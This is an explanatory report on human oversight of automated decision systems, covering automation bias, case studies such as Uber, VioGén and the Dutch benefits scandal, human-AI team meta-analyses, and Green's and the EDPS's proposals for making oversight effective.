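Compensation cannot undo a death or a night in a cell, so people at risk gain more from overseers who catch errors in time. An overseer can fail by not noticing the error, by noticing something odd but believing the system, by disbelieving the system but leaving its output in place, or by correcting the output too late. The table shows where the checks failed in each case.

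| Overseer's task | Time available | Can anyone check the truth? | Who bears the harm | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a scan with AI | Minutes | Yes, with a biopsy or later scan | The patient | Not noticed, or noticed but believed |
| Supervising Uber's test car | Seconds | Yes, by watching the road | The pedestrian | Not noticed until too late |
| Rating a woman's risk with VioGén | Up to 72 hours | The answers, yes; the rating, only across many cases | The woman | Unclear; officers may not have noticed, or may have believed the rating |
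| Reviewing a Dutch benefit application | Weeks or months | The application, yes; discrimination, only in the model or across many cases | The parent | Not noticed by reviewers; later disbelieved but not overridden |
| Choosing applicants for jobs or loans | Minutes to days | Only partly, and fairness only across many cases | The applicant | Not noticed, or not acted on despite a warning |
| Checking a police face match | Hours to days | Yes, with an alibi | The person arrested | Believed, then corrected too late |
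| Checking a flagged airline passenger | Varies | Often, with a date of birth or passport number | The passenger | None in most cases |

In every row, someone other than the overseer bears the main harm. Overseers may worry more about being blamed for an override than about that harm, and the EDPS also sees fear of blame as a reason why some leave a wrong output in place.

Evidence of the error usually existed outside the system's output. It was on the road ahead of the Uber car, in Alvi Choudhury's record of work meetings, or in a comparison of refusal rates that no loan officer had seen. Gaube and colleagues treat being able to act on such evidence as separate from having it, noticing it and interpreting it correctly.

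The checks failed for different reasons. Dutch officials had no information about the nationality indicator. The Uber operator was not watching the road, and the officers in Choudhury's case looked at both faces but misjudged them. A clearer screen might have helped some of these people, but it would not have helped Sandra Palmen, who understood the tax authority's error but had no power to withdraw its demands.

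More time did not reliably lead to better checks. Dutch officials had weeks to check each case but rarely made the phone call that might have settled it.

### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people using AI with people and AI systems working separately. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

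People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). This puts the average person with AI at roughly the 74th percentile of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the AI alone or the person alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team's experiments show both patterns:

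| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 birds, the AI alone made 27 errors and people and the AI together made ten, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27. With hotel reviews, people changed at least four right answers per 100 to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Many overseers are worse at the task than the system, because their employer bought it to outperform them.

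These losses also appear with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss did not appear when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same team found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval overlaps with the one from the team's 2024 analysis, so this does not show that the loss has grown.

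AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses also combine very different tasks, so the averages are a poor guide to results at any particular hospital or bank.

A hospital that switches to a better AI system may make fewer mistakes than before. The loss in the 2024 results is relative to the AI alone, and people's own performance improved by more when the AI was stronger than they were (g = 0.74). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far when it infers from those results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

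The averages also give every mistake equal weight, although some do far more harm than others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with the system to get a better result than either the person or the system could alone. An overseer can miss the third goal and still prevent the worst harms.

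The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two). This link is exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding fits the contrast between airline reviewers, who could check a passport number, and police officers, who repeated the software's comparison of two faces.

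### Judging before seeing the output

An overseer who records their own answer before seeing the system's can compare the two. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think a case through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

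*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such measures on online volunteers, who relied on wrong AI advice significantly less than people who only saw an explanation of the advice. The measures helped people who enjoy demanding thinking most, so they may do less for overseers who are already inclined to accept whatever the screen shows.

Another approach is to ask the overseer why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which this also reduced reliance on bad advice, but people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital that chose software by staff preference might therefore reject the version that catches the most errors. Too much interruption can also overload overseers and make their work worse.

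The evidence from professionals is weaker. The radiology trainees who rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their answers, but no comparison group saw the output first. The eye-tracking experiment suggests that recording findings first could help considerably, because breast screening readers found far fewer of the cancers the tool had missed when they used it than when they read without it. They could have avoided most of that loss if they had recorded their findings before seeing the tool's output and never withdrawn them, but some would probably have changed their minds when the tool marked nothing.

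Judging first also takes time, because the reader must search the whole scan and then look again. A police officer using VioGén could record a rating before seeing the computed one, but the operator of a moving car has no time for two judgements. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision only in tasks that are not time-sensitive. It also points out that comparing the two answers can reveal automation bias, which an override rate alone cannot.

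### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations meant to help overseers find errors can make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of their choices. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study in which explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked still increased people's trust.

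The EDPS also cites a more encouraging study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that explanations can reduce automation bias if the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have a reason to care about the result, such as money. Simple explanations did harm in another study, and the difference may be whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify independently.

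In the earlier triage example, the tool might explain level 4 by citing the patient's normal pulse. A nurse who knows that beta-blockers slow the pulse could see the flaw at once, but to one who doesn't, the explanation would sound like a good reason to let the patient wait.

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations or confidence displays on people's performance with AI. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains for people using AI over people working alone (p = 0.002), but this does not show that explanations help overseers catch mistakes. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its errors.

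Confidence scores have a similar weakness. The EDPS recommends them, and an overseer can use a low score to decide which outputs to check more closely. But when the system gives a wrong output a high score, the overseer has less reason to check it.

### Planted errors and training

Airport security software known as Threat Image Projection inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable intervals, then shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar tests to keep overseers of AI systems alert, but gives no figure for how many more real threats screeners find as a result.

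Planted errors could counteract the reluctance to object that develops when errors are rare. Suppose a system is wrong in ten of 1,000 cases and the hospital adds 42 planted errors. The overseer then sees 52 errors in 1,042 cases, or about 5%. By the formula given earlier, an overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object when the evidence for an error is 19 times, instead of 99 times, stronger than the evidence against it.

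The overseer's detection rate can also be estimated from the planted cases. If the overseer catches 21 of the 42, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. The rate can't be estimated from the ten real errors because nobody knows which cases they are.

The test is useful only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and the hospital must remove them before anyone acts on them. A bank could plant a wrongly recorded career break in a loan file, but it could not use a single file to test whether a loan officer notices a gap in refusal rates, because the gap shows only across many files.

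Training seems to help most when it includes the system's failures. The EDPS cites research on process control in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. But Green argues that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check, which fits the results of the prescribing experiment and the GPT-4o trial. Still, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may gain more from language models if they are also trained in AI.

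Professional expertise may protect people from automation bias better than a short course does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which 20 resident doctors judged written breast-imaging cases. Those at the higher level of training were much less susceptible to the bias (odds ratio 0.09). If it affected half of the junior doctors' decisions, that ratio would mean it affected about 8% of the senior doctors' decisions. But the sample is very small, and in the mammography experiment wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Expertise also takes years to acquire, so the finding is more useful to hospitals for hiring doctors than for training them.

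### Time, authority and records

Overseers with too little time are likely to rely more on the system. Time pressure had this effect in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, and the EDPS cites similar research from aviation. In the prescribing experiment, however, interruptions and more complex cases made no significant difference. None of these studies measured how many more errors professionals catch when their workload is reduced.

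Some overseers also need protection from their own managers. The EDPS describes software that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many sent them without proper review. Reflection prompts would do little to help staff in either position, because their employers had given them reasons not to act on their doubts.

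Employers can monitor how often overseers override a system, but a higher rate is not always better. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer overrides 5% of the outputs at random to look independent, the reviewer will on average correct half an error and create more than 49 new ones. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He therefore wants agencies to record overrides and check them for racial disparities. Agencies would also need to compare overrides with later outcomes to find out whether the overrides were right.

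The people affected can supply evidence too. The EDPS recommends appeal channels and feedback forms, and wants organisations to look for patterns in the answers. Overseers could have learned something important by listening to Choudhury, who offered the police evidence of where he had been, and to Dutch parents who asked which document was missing.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green thinks governments rely far too much on oversight by individuals. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others emphasise the official's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement without defining what counts as meaningful.

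He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. He concludes that a rule requiring them to do so makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency blame the person at the screen when something goes wrong.

Green illustrates the second step with a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a clearly incorrect face match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

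Green also criticises a decision by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any decision, and that it has to be reliable enough if it does.

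Green's alternative would require an agency to show, before it uses a system, that the use is acceptable at all, that the algorithm is reliable, and that the decision does not depend too much on individual judgement. The agency would also have to test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use it. A democratic body would review the results and could refuse permission. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

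Green does not want to remove overseers. He accepts that measures such as judging first can help, and mentions an American child welfare service whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors. But he argues that an agency needs proof that such oversight works before relying on it.

### The case for better individual oversight

Supporters of individual oversight point to the errors that remain after testing. A system can pass every test and still be applied to a patient, a road or a family unlike any in its data. The overseer may be the only person who can see this before the output takes effect.

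They also want evidence, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking whether oversight complies with the law. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that staff have received training and that a stop button exists. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how many wrong outputs they find and correct. A checklist needs few resources, but an auditor who relies on it may approve oversight that does not work. Experiments provide better evidence but need specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the system's next version. Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubts.

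The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight cannot repair a defective system and that some systems need public approval before use, but it devotes much of its paper to improving the overseer's work. It also describes the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into institutions. Organisations would have to justify each system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish test results, and people could challenge the outcome in court. The EDPS warns that these measures may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased.

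### Both proposals against the cases

Green's approach fits the Dutch case well, because examining the scorecard before launch could have revealed problems that no amount of training would have shown the reviewing officials. But institutional review can also fail, as the early inquiries by the deputy ombudsman and the data protection authority did. For prior approval to work, reviewers would have needed access to the model itself and the power to reject it.

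The hiring and lending experiment resembles the test Green proposes. An employer with the same result would have to change the software or stop using it. Asking recruiters to think longer about each file would not reveal unequal rejection rates, so someone would still have to compare the groups.

Uber would also have struggled to prove that one person could watch the road for hours, since its operators had repeatedly broken its rule on phone use. A requirement to prove this might have kept a second person in the car. The camera that Uber installed after the crash is an example of the other approach, since it was meant to make the individual more attentive.

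The Swedish breast-screening trial tested radiologists and AI together, much as Green recommends, and the arrangement met the trial's standard. That result supports using the system, but a woman whose cancer the AI fails to mark still depends on the radiologist searching the whole image. Having radiologists judge the image before they see the AI's marks is therefore still worth testing.

The tests of VioGén suggested earlier could show whether officers raise the right ratings. But even a well-tested formula cannot account for a threat that its questionnaire leaves out, so the officer who hears about such a threat needs the time and confidence to raise the woman's rating.

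Green favours banning police face recognition. Without the technology, police would probably not have arrested Choudhury for this burglary, but they would also lose true matches. A narrower remedy would have required officers to check his alibi before arresting him. Such checks seem to work for airline passengers, although that does not settle whether authorities should screen every passenger.
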